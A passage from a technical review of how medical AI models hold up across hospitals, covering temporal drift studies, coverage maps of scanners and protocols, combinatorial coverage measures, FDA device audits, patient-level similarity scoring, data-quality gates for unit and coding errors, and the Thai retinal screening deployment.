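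The conversion is also another preprocessing step that can go wrong. Two hospitals can follow the standard and still map similar local items to different concepts, with one choosing a general code for glucose and the other a specific one. A research copy in the standard format also may not match what the live system delivers, as the two data routes in Michigan showed. Adopting OMOP or FHIR makes a model much easier to install at a hospital, but its accuracy there still needs to be tested.

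### Models that kept their accuracy

Some models do not degrade over time. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues studied six models that predicted acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at a German community hospital and at the heart and diabetes centre, using datasets of 189,775 and 180,976 cases. They fitted each model to data from earlier years and tested it on each later year, up to 2021. AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.98 and did not differ significantly between any two years for any model, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

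This is good evidence that a decline like the one in Boston is not inevitable. However, it only covers change over time within a hospital, because every model stayed at the hospital that supplied its training data. The researchers also scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record is fullest and prediction is easiest. Most of them worked for Dedalus, the company behind the models, which is a reason to want independent confirmation but not to dismiss the results.

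Other measures did change at the community hospital, where the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had caught every case, only about 14% of flagged patients in 2018 and 10% in 2021 would have had sepsis. Alerts probably rose because records had grown longer, and with more observations per patient, more people crossed the threshold. But the heart centre's records also grew and its alert rates stayed level, so the effect of longer records was hard to predict.

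Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that these changes did not affect the models' clinical usefulness, because net benefit did not differ significantly between years. Net benefit is the number of true alerts minus the number of false alerts, with each false alert weighted by p/(1 − p), where p is the threshold probability. The sepsis threshold was 2.67%, so about 36 false alerts cancel one true alert. The extra 53 alerts per 1,000 patients therefore lower net benefit by the equivalent of only about 1.5 true alerts. That weighting is reasonable if an alert means a quick look at the patient, but nurses who receive almost 50% more alerts may disagree. Net benefit also doesn't account for alerts that staff begin to ignore.

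Calibration for kidney injury was stable at both hospitals, while calibration for sepsis shifted at both and calibration for delirium shifted at one. Reducing the number of patients and cases in the kidney data did not reproduce the shift. The researchers suspect that the labels explain the difference, because kidney injury is defined by a fixed rule based on laboratory values, whereas sepsis and delirium depend on the codes that staff assign at discharge, and coding habits change. If they are right, some apparent model drift reflects changes in how the disease is defined.

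### Tracing a gap to its cause

A gap between internal and external results is not enough to identify its cause. In the invented model from the theory section, diseased patients score 2 points higher than healthy ones on average, each group has a standard deviation of 1, and AUROC is 92%. Suppose AUROC is 80% at another hospital. Any one of three differences could produce that result. Patients there may have milder disease, so that they score only 1.2 points higher than healthy ones on average. The scanner may be noisier and raise the standard deviation to 1.67. Or the model may work exactly as before, but 28% of the patients labelled as diseased are in fact healthy.

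The remedies differ. The people who run the scanner would have to deal with noise, experts would have to reread cases with wrong labels, and milder disease may need no remedy at all. Retraining would help little in any of these cases because the model already ranks patients about as well as the available information allows. Retraining would help if the model had learned a shortcut or a set of item numbers that the new hospital does not use. Training a second model on the new hospital's data helps distinguish these situations. If the second model does no better on the same test cases, the first probably transferred well and the cases are harder. In the results of Zech and colleagues, the first model lost 0.085 at NIH but scored 0.033 below a model trained on NIH data.

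Removing one suspected cause and testing again gives more direct evidence. Pneumonia models may rely on the direction of the X-ray beam, since staff usually image very sick patients in bed from the front and others standing, from the back. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a classifier so that its output did not depend on beam direction. This classifier did better at an outside hospital than a standard one, which suggests that beam direction was part of the problem. It doesn't explain every loss of accuracy, though, because Rafferty and Rajan used only X-rays taken from the back, and most of their networks still lost much of their accuracy on other hospitals' images.

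## Coverage audits: which sites, devices and protocols have been tested

Before a hospital installs a model, it can check whether anyone has tested the model on the hospital's machines, protocols and records. A coverage map shows this in a table. The method below is simple, but no standard prescribes it, and much of the work is getting the counts.

### Building the map

The rows of the map come from factors, the features of a case that might affect the model: site, maker and model of machine, software version, protocol and pattern of missing data. Image headers hold many of these. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) records tube current and the reconstruction kernel (a filter that sharpens or smooths the picture) for CT, magnet strength and echo time for MRI, and probe frequency for ultrasound. It also checks that the values are consistent and plausible, which matters here because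 a wrong header puts a case in the wrong row.

A coverage map can easily include too many factors. *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs* (2023) counted the combinations of scanner model, field strength, slice thickness and other settings in a collection of breast scans. Of the 114 combinations in the test scans, 71 (62%) never occurred in the training scans. A map at that level of detail would be mostly empty even for a model tested on scans from its own collection. Numerical settings therefore need wide bands, such as thin and thick slices, and a factor should stay only if there is some reason to think it affects the model's output.

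For each cell, the hospital needs the number of development cases and test cases, and how many of each had the disease, because sensitivity is calculated only from diseased cases. In a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, 1,000 test cases from one machine include about ten cancers. If the model detects nine of ten, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 100%, so the model could be missing more than two cancers in five. If it detects 90 of 100, the sensitivity is the same but the interval narrows to about 82–95%.

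In *The Challenge Dataset* (2022), Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues calculate how many diseased cases a hospital needs to test sensitivity. The hospital states the sensitivity it expects and the minimum it would accept for the lower confidence limit. The table gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of meeting that minimum, if the expected sensitivity is correct.

| Expected sensitivity | Lower limit 70% | Lower limit 80% | Lower limit 85% |
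|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 94 | 304 |
| 95% | 19 | 37 | 68 |

The same numbers apply to healthy cases and specificity. A cell can be labeled "supported" if it has enough diseased and healthy test cases and the model did well enough on them, "weak" if it has some cases but too few, and "empty" if it has none. A cell with enough cases where the model did badly needs a different label, because more testing would not fix the model's performance.

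The last column gives the expected local volume, which the hospital can count from its image archive without knowing any diagnoses. These counts help decide which gaps to address first. An empty cell that will cover a fifth of the patients needs testing before the model goes live, but if it will cover only two patients a year, it may be simpler not to use the model for them.

### Ultrasound machines in Toronto

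In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) published the counts for a worked example. Their model, developed at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis (kidney swelling caused by poor drainage) to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will require surgery. The developers tested it first on a random 20% of the original data and then in two silent trials.

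Between the original data and the first trial, Philips machines fell from 60% of kidneys to 23%, while Toshiba rose from 31% to 53% and Samsung from 2% to 15%. The map below shows what the developers could have known at the start of the trial. The paper does not split the random test set by machine, so the fourth column is a fifth of the third. A rating of "supported" requires at least 33 obstructed test kidneys, which suits the model's target sensitivity of 90% and a fairly lenient lower limit of 70%.

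| Machine | Kidneys in original data | Obstructed | Obstructed in test set, expected | Share of first silent trial | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 992 | 101 | 20 | 23% | Weak |
| Toshiba | 517 | 69 | 14 | 53% | Weak |
| GE | 45 | 8 | 1 or 2 | 2% | Weak |
| Samsung | 36 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 15% | Probably empty |
| Acuson, ATL, Siemens | 51 | 7 | 1 or 2 | 0% | Weak, but no longer needed |
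| "Outside" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% | Empty |
| All machines | 1,643 | 187 | 37 | 100% | Supported |

(The paper prints a total of 78 Samsung kidneys for the first trial, but its own figures for obstructed and healthy kidneys add up to 80, which also makes the column total correct.)

The test set had just enough obstructed kidneys to estimate one sensitivity for all machines together (bottom row). Most of those kidneys came from Philips and Toshiba machines, so the estimate is almost no evidence of how well the model works on Samsung machines. Even if both of Samsung's obstructed kidneys had been in the test set and the model had detected both, the confidence interval for its sensitivity on Samsung machines would have been 16–100%.

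In the first trial, 25 of the 35 kidneys with "outside" images, presumably from other hospitals, had an obstruction, compared with 111 of 488 imaged on the hospital's own machines. In the second trial, 2 of the 11 kidneys with outside images had one. A model trained on the first trial's data could learn that an outside image means an obstruction, much as the pneumonia networks learned to recognise Mount Sinai. The developers added that trial's data when they retrained the model, but they report no separate results for outside images, so there is no way to tell whether it learned this shortcut.

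All of these counts overstate coverage, because the 1,643 "kidneys" came from only 294 patients, who have at most 588 kidneys between them. Many of the entries must therefore be repeat scans of the same kidney. The 187 obstructed entries came from 54 patients, and the two on Samsung machines could be one child scanned twice. Repeat scans of a child resemble each other, so a model that misreads one is likely to misread the next. It is safest to count patients, or at least to report both patients and entries.

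In the second silent trial, the retrained model's sensitivity was 96% on Philips machines, 97% on Toshiba and 100% on Samsung. Kwong and colleagues report a confidence interval of 100–100% for Samsung, but that result is based on only 17 obstructed kidneys, and an exact calculation gives about 80–100%. The trial's 75 obstructed kidneys came from 28 patients, so those 17 may come from only about six children. Counting each child once, six out of six gives an interval of 54–100%. Coverage of Samsung machines has improved from probably none to weak.

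The same published table contains an example of a missing-data factor. Staff had not recorded the width of the renal pelvis, a standard measure of the swelling, for 52% of kidneys in the original data, compared with only 1% in the first trial. The change did not harm this model, which does not use the measurement. For a model that did, the cell "measurement missing" would have had many development cases and almost no local patients.

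The main cause of the model's problems in the first trial was a change in image file format, which a map of machines alone would not have shown. File format and preprocessing version therefore belong among the factors to map, although few people would think to list them.

### Finding combinations that nobody has tested

A model may have been tested on every machine and every protocol but not on every combination of the two. The number of combinations grows quickly with more factors, and five factors with four values each give 1,024. Two algorithms from outside medicine help to search these combinations.

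*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a method for finding the broadest gaps in a dataset. A pattern fixes the values of some factors and leaves the rest open, as in "machine B, any software, ward". Its coverage is the number of cases that match it, and it is uncovered if that number is below a chosen threshold. Removing one fixed value gives a parent, so the parents here are "machine B" and "ward". The method lists only maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered patterns whose parents are all covered. This avoids repetition, because any more specific version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered.

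Suppose that a developer has tested a model on these diseased patients and no others, and that the threshold is 33.

| Machine | Software | Place | Diseased test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Clinic | 40 |
| A | Old | Ward | 35 |
| A | New | Clinic | 33 |
| B | Old | Clinic | 33 |

Three pairs of values have no cases: machine B with the new software, machine B on the ward, and the new software on the ward. An audit that checked one factor at a time would miss these gaps because every value passes on its own, with 33 cases for machine B, 33 for the new software and 35 for the ward. The three pairs are the maximal uncovered patterns. The four untested three-way combinations each contain at least one of these pairs, so they need no separate entry.

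The simplest version of the search starts with the pattern that leaves every value open and fixes one more value at each step. When it reaches an uncovered pattern, it records that pattern and skips all more specific versions of it. Another algorithm selects new cases to collect by choosing, at each step, the combination that fills the most gaps. Here, patients scanned on the ward on machine B with the new software match all three uncovered pairs, so collecting 33 of them would cover every pair. Three of the three-way combinations would still have no cases, and clinicians would need to judge whether that matters.

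Real data give similar results to the toy example. In 6,889 US criminal records with four factors and a threshold of ten, Asudeh and colleagues found that every individual value was covered, but they also found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them pairs. A sample of 1,000 rental listings with 13 factors had several thousand such patterns. Most involved five or six factors, and fewer than forty were pairs, so stopping at pairs keeps the list short enough to read. An expert also has to remove impossible combinations, such as a protocol that a particular machine cannot run.

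The other algorithm compares two datasets directly. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined the measure, and Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, described the idea in a draft paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It comes from software testing, where most faults involve the interaction of only a few components. For pairs of factors,

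coverage difference = (pairs of values that occur locally but not in the test data) / (pairs of values that occur locally)

It is 0 if the test data include every local pair and 1 if they include none. Suppose the hospital in the toy example has moved all its machines to the new software.

| Machine | Software | Place | Local patients a month | Pairs missing from the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
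| A | New | Clinic | 700 | None |
| A | New | Ward | 50 | New software with ward |
| B | New | Clinic | 250 | Machine B with new software |

Two of the seven different pairs that occur locally are missing from the test data, so the difference is 2/7, or 0.29. The difference is 0 for single values and 2/3 for three-way combinations.

The measure does not account for the number of patients. A pair counts as present if it has one test case, and a missing pair has the same weight whether it affects one patient or most of them. In the table, 30% of local patients have a missing pair. If 700 patients came through the ward and 50 through the clinic on machine A, that share would be 95%, but the coverage difference would still be 0.29. A hospital that uses the measure should report the share of affected patients alongside it.

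### Whether coverage predicts errors

Both methods find gaps correctly, since that is a matter of counting. It is less clear whether models make more errors in the gaps.

The evidence for maximal uncovered patterns comes from the criminal records. Asudeh and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending without any Hispanic women in the training data, then tested it on 20 of them. Accuracy was below 50%. It improved as they added Hispanic women to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40, while accuracy for everyone stayed at 76%. This supports the concern that overall accuracy can hide a gap, though in a test of 20 people, each person changes the result by five percentage points. The effect of leaving a group out of training also varied, with accuracy of 59% for men of "other" races and 39% for women of "other" races when each group was left out.

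In the best-known test of the coverage difference, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it falls into when a second network arranges the images by appearance. An image counted as covered if every pair of its factor values occurred in the upright images.

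| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues emphasise that the network did much worse on uncovered images. But sorting images into covered and uncovered required knowing the true digit, which is equivalent to a diagnosis, so a hospital could not do this for a new patient. The measure also tracked accuracy in only one direction. As accuracy fell, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily, but the share of new pairs absent from the model's training data, which a hospital would want to know, stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle.

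The choice of factors mattered even more. When Cody and colleagues left out the region factor, the relationship between coverage and error disappeared, because rotation hardly affects the ink or the loop. The Toronto map has the same weakness if it lists machines but not file formats.

This research has included one small medical dataset, which covers 569 breast tumours from Wisconsin. Cody and Freeman (2023) used it with five other public datasets in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*. They compared the training data with the test cases that a model classified correctly and with those it misclassified. In nearly every experiment, the misclassified cases lacked more of the combinations found in the training data, and Cody and Freeman concluded that coverage can anticipate error.

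That conclusion does not follow from the method as they describe it. A small group contains fewer combinations than a large one, whatever its members are like. With about 114 breast tumours in each test set and an accuracy of around 90%, the model would get roughly 103 cases right and 11 wrong, so the group of wrong cases would look less like the training data even if the errors fell at random. The difference nearly vanished in only one experiment, where the model was right 48% of the time and the two groups were therefore nearly equal in size. Cody and Freeman also found that the difference grew with accuracy, which a shrinking group of errors would also produce.

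The Wisconsin test used random splits and did not include hospital or machine as a factor, and Asudeh and colleagues used no medical data. *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs* counted missing combinations of real scanner settings to describe its datasets, but did not test whether models fail on those combinations. These algorithms are useful for deciding where to test next, but a low coverage difference is not evidence that a model is safe.

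### What authorised devices report

A hospital can fill in its own volumes, but it usually has to get the counts of development and test cases from the manufacturer. Published audits suggest that it will often find little information about those counts.

A 2021 review examined 130 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between January 2015 and December 2020. According to PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*, 93 of the 130 (72%) had no publicly reported assessment at more than one site. Tests of 126 devices used data collected before deployment, and none of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study. The reviewers also trained models to detect a collapsed lung and found that they performed much worse at other hospitals.

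That review is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers devices approved up to 2020 and the number of approved devices has since grown several times over. It also covered only public information, so some of the 93 manufacturers may have tested at several sites without publishing the results, although a hospital cannot tell an unpublished test from one that was never done.

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026) summarises two larger audits published in 2025. Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined 903 FDA-approved devices. About half had a reported clinical performance study, and the documents for a quarter stated that there had been none. Fewer than a third of the reported studies gave results by sex, and only a quarter by age group. Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 devices, of which 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, some of them repeatedly.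 Devices without clinical validation had more recalls per device. This association may not be causal, because companies that skip validation may well differ in other ways.

The figures Coleman quotes do not include the number of sites or the makes of machine, so they cannot be used to update the figure of 93 of 130. They do show that half of the devices had no reported performance study, so a full set of counts by scanner and software version seems a lot to expect.

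Manufacturers also have reasons to withhold the counts. Coleman points out that training data are valuable property and that some companies may fear public criticism of gaps in them. But a table of test cases by machine reveals much less than the images would, and a hospital is well placed to ask for one before it signs a contract.

If the manufacturer refuses, the hospital can fill the most important cells itself. Sanayei and colleagues did this for chest X-rays at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario. They tested 410 images, about 1% of the 40,000 the site produces each year. Of these, 250 were chosen at random and the rest were difficult cases, such as poor-quality images and urgent findings. Sensitivity differed from the developers' figures by 20.7% and specificity by 10.5%. A hospital could test individual machines the same way by collecting at least 33 diseased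 cases for each machine that matters, though this could take years for a rare disease.

### Covered categories and uncovered patients

The main objection to coverage mapping is that patients in the same cell can be very different. Suppose a model detects 98% of ordinary cancers on one scanner but only 20% of an unusual type that makes up a tenth of the total. Its overall sensitivity on that scanner is about 90%, and with enough cases the cell will be marked as supported. The model will probably still miss the cancer in a patient who has the unusual type.

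Evidence supports the objection. In the Ontario test, all the images came from one health system, yet the gap in sensitivity was 43.4% for critical findings, about twice the overall gap. When the digits were rotated by 45°, 83% of the images were covered, but the network still got about half of those wrong. *Mind the Gap* had already found that models did worst on a scanner included in all their training.

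Adding factors helps only up to a point. Each new factor splits the cells, so each cell has fewer cases and a wider interval. With 100 diseased test cases and five two-way factors, each cell would have about three cases on average. A map detailed enough to describe an individual patient would have no test cases in most of its cells.

A coverage map can also wrongly suggest that a model will fail at a site. Several of the networks trained on American X-rays did well in Spain, which a map would have shown as empty. Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu have argued for "selective deployment", which means using a model only for groups in which it performs well. One of their examples is a breast cancer model whose training data included only women. Coleman replies that a rule based on categories can deny a model to patients whose images it would have read correctly.

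The map is still useful, since it was never meant to predict results for individual patients. The Samsung row in Toronto was worth testing however much Samsung patients vary. But a supported cell should be taken to mean only that the model works on average there, and finding the exceptions takes another method.

### Scoring how similar each patient is

Coleman, who leads work on health-care AI at the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, proposes to move from categories to individual patients. In his Digital Similarity Analysis, software would compare a patient's image with the images used to develop the device, before the device reads it. The score would combine four quantities:

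1. the image's similarity to the training images as a whole;
2. the percentage of training images that are highly similar to it;
3. its similarity to the test images as a whole;
4. its similarity to the closest single test image.

The test images would carry more weight because the manufacturer checked the device's performance on them. If the score were low, the doctor could not use the device, ask for further confirmation of its result, or trust the result less. The manufacturer or an outside company would run the comparison on a secure system, so the hospital would never see the development images.

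Because the score would depend on the image itself, an unfamiliar scanner, an odd camera angle or a wrong file format might lower it even if nobody had included them in a coverage map. It also would not need manufacturers to publish their data, which they are reluctant to do. Coleman proposes the score but reports no test of it. He says that an unusual image does not mean the device will fail, and that the thresholds have yet to be worked out. He suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, which has 1,380 facilities.

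A high score could be wrong for several reasons, one of which is that the software may compare the wrong features. Coleman wants a general comparison of images, to avoid copying each device's secret design, and he lists existing algorithms that could contribute. One of them, SIFT, matches features whatever their size or rotation. But rotation reduced the digit network's accuracy from 99% to 17%, and it also changed the predictions of Young and colleagues' skin cancer models. A score based mainly on SIFT would still be high for rotated images.

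Measures of overall similarity can also miss small features. A lesion 10 pixels across occupies about 0.04% of a 500-by-500-pixel image, so averaging over the whole image would make a scan with a type of lesion new to the device look almost the same as a scan without one.

The score as described rises with closeness to a test image, whether or not the device read that image correctly. A patient whose scan closely resembles a cancer that the device missed in testing would get a high score, when a warning would be more appropriate. This seems fairly easy to fix, because the manufacturer knows which test cases the device got wrong and could report accuracy among the patient's nearest neighbours. If few of those neighbours had the disease, the small-cell problem would return, but it would at least be visible.

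The fourth quantity tends to rise with the number of test images, because a larger collection is more likely to include an image that resembles the patient's. A manufacturer with a large collection would therefore give higher scores even if the extra images added no information about the device. A single odd test image could also make a whole class of odd patients look covered.

The score uses only the image, so, like any test of the inputs alone, it cannot detect a change in how a hospital defines the disease or in how common the disease is. Coleman thinks the idea could extend to heart tracings and sound recordings, where the same limit would apply.

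It would not be hard to study whether these problems are serious in practice. Researchers could take patients with confirmed diagnoses, calculate the score without looking at the device's results, and compare the device's sensitivity and specificity between patients with low and high scores. They would have to do this within each make of scanner as well as overall. If every low score came from one make, the software would be a much more expensive way to get information already in the coverage map.

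## Data-quality gates: checks before the model runs

Even if a coverage map shows that a model works on a hospital's machines, the model can fail suddenly when a laboratory changes a unit of measurement. Guan and colleagues call a gradual decline after a shift in the data a "soft failure" and a sudden error caused by a single bad input a "hard failure". Data-quality gates guard mainly against hard failures.

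A data-quality gate needs checks on individual patients and on batches, such as everyone admitted in a day. A blank heart rate may be normal for one patient, but if it is blank for all 200 patients admitted that day, a connection has probably broken. Batch checks can miss a single absurd value, because one value among thousands hardly moves a daily average.

### The checks in order

| Step | One patient or a batch | A fault it can find | Usual action |
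|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and file format | One patient | A result arrives in µmol/L but the model expects mg/dL | Convert if the unit is certain, otherwise hold |
| Plausible range | One patient | An adult's creatinine is 88.4 mg/dL | Hold and ask the laboratory |
| Missing rate | Batch | Heart rate has been blank for everyone since midnight | Stop the model and call the data team |
| Scanner header and pixels | Both | Images come from a machine nobody has tested | Warn, or hold until someone has tested it |
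| Image quality or unfamiliarity | One patient | A photograph is too dark to read | Retake it, then send it to a clinician |

The schema check comes before the range check because a range check makes sense only if the software has found the right field and unit. The schema check compares names, types, units and codes with those the model expects. For images, it also covers the file format, which was the main problem in the Toronto ultrasound trial. Many data sources come without a schema, according to *Deequ*, a paper on Amazon's data-checking software, so someone may have to write one first.

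The missing-rate check compares the share of blanks in each field with the share in a reference period. If the reference share is p and the batch has n patients, chance alone will rarely move the share by more than 3√(p(1 − p)/n). For example, if 60% of patients normally have no lactate result and the hospital sees 200 patients a day, the daily limit is about 10 percentage points. A renamed field, which leaves the value blank for everyone, would exceed that limit on the first day. A rise from 60% to 65% would not, but it would exceed the limit for a week's data, which is 3.9 points with 1,400 patients. In 2008, the Boston intensive-care units changed record systems, which left the old heart-rate item empty. This check would have easily detected that change.

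The check must run before any software fills in missing values. *Deequ* notes that developers commonly replace missing entries with default values, and that badly chosen defaults can change a model's predictions. A broken feed may then look like data from healthy patients. If the source stores only "present" or "absent", the gate can at least track the share recorded "present". In the theory section's example, that share fell from 45% to 20%, a drop of about seven standard errors with 200 patients.

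For images, the next step is to read the header. In DICOM, the standard format for medical images, the header describes how staff took the image. *The Protocol Genome* (Joseph, 2025) lists the header fields that record settings affecting the image, and a gate can look these up in the coverage map. The gate needs to allow for variation in protocol names because they are often free text, such as Joseph's example "CHEST_PE_PROTOCOL (HIGH RES)". An exact-match check would fail whenever a technician typed the name differently.

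A header can be blank or wrong, so the gate should also examine the pixels. One simple test, which could have caught Mount Sinai's reversed chest X-rays, correlates each X-ray with the average of many normal ones. Reversing black and white turns a correlation of 0.7 into −0.7, whatever the header contains. A hospital can check how reliable its headers are by having someone compare a sample of images with their headers. Even if all 300 headers in a sample are right, up to about 1% of the hospital's headers could still be wrong.

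The last check scores each image for quality or unfamiliarity. Guan and colleagues define an anomaly as an input that occurs in current use but lies outside the range of what the development data could contain. Detectors can only approximate this range because they are built from a finite sample. One common way is to convert the image into an embedding, measure its distance from the nearest development images, and flag the image if that distance is greater than the distances for 99% of known good images.

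That threshold gives a 1% false-alarm rate only on images like those used to set it. Frotscher and colleagues had this problem with their fixed threshold for brain scans. A hospital should therefore set the threshold on its own images. It should also compare the model's error rates on flagged and unflagged images, because the model may still perform well on unfamiliar images.

The right action after a failed check depends on who can repair the fault. A warning lets the result through with a note, which is reasonable if the fault is probably harmless, though staff stop reading warnings that appear every day. A hold keeps the result back until someone has dealt with the fault. It needs a named person and a deadline, or the patient may get neither the model's result nor the examination it replaced. If nobody can repair the data in time, a clinician should assess the patient without the model.

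### A creatinine result in the wrong unit

When a laboratory switches from reporting creatinine in mg/dL to µmol/L, a healthy adult's result of 1.0 arrives as 88.4, but the model still processes it as mg/dL.

If the message includes the unit, the schema check finds the mismatch and the software can divide by 88.4. But some interfaces send only the number because the unit is stored in their settings. The schema check then passes a value of 88.4, since it is a valid decimal in the right field.

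The range check then catches it. An upper limit of 30 mg/dL allows almost any real result, even in severe kidney failure, and 88.4 is far above it. Without this check, a logistic regression with a weight of 0.5 per mg/dL would add 44.2 to the patient's log-odds instead of 0.5 and predict a risk of practically 100% regardless of the other inputs. The error would be harder to notice in a model like Michigan's, which sorts values into five bands, because the result would land in the top band with those of patients who really have kidney disease.

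The same range check fails for a baby. A normal creatinine for an infant is around 0.25 mg/dL, which arrives as 22.1 in µmol/L and passes. In general, if an error multiplies every value by f and the upper limit is U, the check misses the error in any patient whose true value is no more than U/f. For creatinine, that is 30/88.4, or 0.34 mg/dL. Limits for each age group would solve the problem in this case.

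Smaller errors are harder to catch. Blood glucose in mg/dL is 18 times the figure in mmol/L. If the model expects mg/dL, the gate's lower limit might be 10, because real results occasionally fall that low. After a switch to mmol/L, a healthy patient's 90 arrives as 5 and the gate holds it. A diabetic patient's 270 arrives as 15, which passes the gate and enters the model as dangerously low blood sugar.

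A coding error can pass both the unit check and the range check. Some laboratories report urea and others report only the nitrogen in it, and both can use mg/dL. The urea value is 2.14 times as large, so a patient with a normal urea nitrogen of 15 mg/dL has a urea of 32 mg/dL. If that 32 were coded as urea nitrogen, it would look plausible for someone with mild kidney trouble.

| Error | True value | Value received | Unit check | Range check | Median of the batch |
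|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine in µmol/L, adult | 1.0 | 88.4 | Only if the unit arrives | Catches it | Catches it |
| Creatinine in µmol/L, infant | 0.25 | 22.1 | Only if the unit arrives | Misses it | Catches it |
| Glucose in mmol/L, diabetic patient | 270 | 15 | Only if the unit arrives | Misses it | Catches it |
| Weight in pounds instead of kilograms | 70 | 154 | Only if the unit arrives | Misses it | Catches it |
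| Urea instead of urea nitrogen | 15 | 32 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

The batch median does well in the table because a switch at the laboratory changes every patient's result. It does much worse if only part of the data changes. Suppose a laboratory that supplies a tenth of the results starts to send urea. With a typical spread of values, the overall median rises only from 15 to about 16, while that laboratory's own median more than doubles. The gate should therefore calculate a separate median for each laboratory. A median also can't detect a single error, such as a nurse typing one patient's weight in pounds.

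The patient's own history is more useful for catching a single wrong entry. A jump in weight from 70 to 154 kilograms in a month must be an error, probably a value entered in pounds. A doubling of urea nitrogen is harder to judge because acute kidney injury can also cause it. New patients have no earlier results to compare.

### Software for checking data

Commercial software has used such checks for years. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Breck and colleagues (2019) describe a system that hundreds of product teams at Google use to check several petabytes of data a day. They say it is needed partly because machine-learning software tends to "soldier on" when data take an unexpected form. If a field vanished, an ordinary program might crash, but a model would usually still produce a score.

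The system infers a schema from the training data, including each field's type, whether it may be blank, and loose limits on its values. Loose limits reduce false alarms, but if creatinine only has to be non-negative, even a value of 88.4 will pass. The inferred schema also reproduces any errors in the training data. Google's large-scale use of the system is good evidence that automatic checks are practical, but hospitals can learn little from it about which clinical errors the checks would miss.

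Medical researchers can check their data with the Data Quality Dashboard, a tool from OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), the research network behind the OMOP data model. The dashboard runs many checks on a database that a hospital has converted to OMOP. Some test whether the data follow the agreed format, some whether they are complete, and some whether the values are plausible. For most checks, the dashboard calculates the share of records that fail and compares it with a threshold.

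A threshold on the share of failures suits research better than patient care. With a threshold of 5%, a database passes even if 4% of its creatinine results are in the wrong unit. A study of a million patients might still be valid with that many errors, but a live model would give a wrong score to one in 25 of the patients it assesses. The dashboard also checks a stored database, which may differ from the live feed, as it did in Michigan.

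A hospital can test its gate by deliberately adding errors to a copy of its data. *Jenga* describes a general software framework, also called Jenga, that uses artificial errors to test both a model's robustness and the rules meant to catch bad data. The paper lists bugs in preprocessing code and unexpected schema changes as common sources of error. A hospital could copy last month's records, multiply one laboratory's creatinine by 88.4, blank out a field, swap urea for urea nitrogen, and run the altered records through the gate and the model. The main concern is errors that pass the gate and change what clinicians would do.

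### What false alarms cost

If a hospital runs 200 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Real checks are seldom independent, because one slow connection can trip many at once. The average is still two a day, but the alarms come in clusters, and diagnosing one problem can clear a whole cluster.

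Cutting false alarms to one a month would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.017% per check, and therefore wider limits. For the lactate field, with 200 patients a day, the limit would widen from about 9 to 13 percentage points, so the gate would miss some smaller faults or find them later. Alternatively, the gate could raise an alarm only if a check fails two days running. If the days are independent, this leaves one false alarm every 50 days. It also allows one extra day of bad data, which is acceptable for a slowly rising missing rate but not for a unit error.

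Checks on individual patients can be even more burdensome. If a model has 20 inputs, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the gate will wrongly flag 18% of patients. Strict rules for every input could therefore exclude more patients because of false alarms than because of bad data. It makes more sense to hold a patient's case only when the doubtful input could change the decision. The software can check this by recalculating the score with values from across the doubtful input's plausible range. If the score stays on the same side of the threshold, a warning is enough.

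### Retinal screening in Thailand

The best-known account of a gate in ordinary clinics comes from screening in Thailand for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness if it isn't found early. Nurses there photograph the retina and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an *MIT Technology Review* article from April 2020, Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, and a reading could take up to ten weeks. A Google model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

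Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model. Google had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold. In the clinics, where nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, the model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

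Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses objected most when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing pictures in the hope that the system would accept them. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that slow internet connections made this worse, with each image taking 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said the clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

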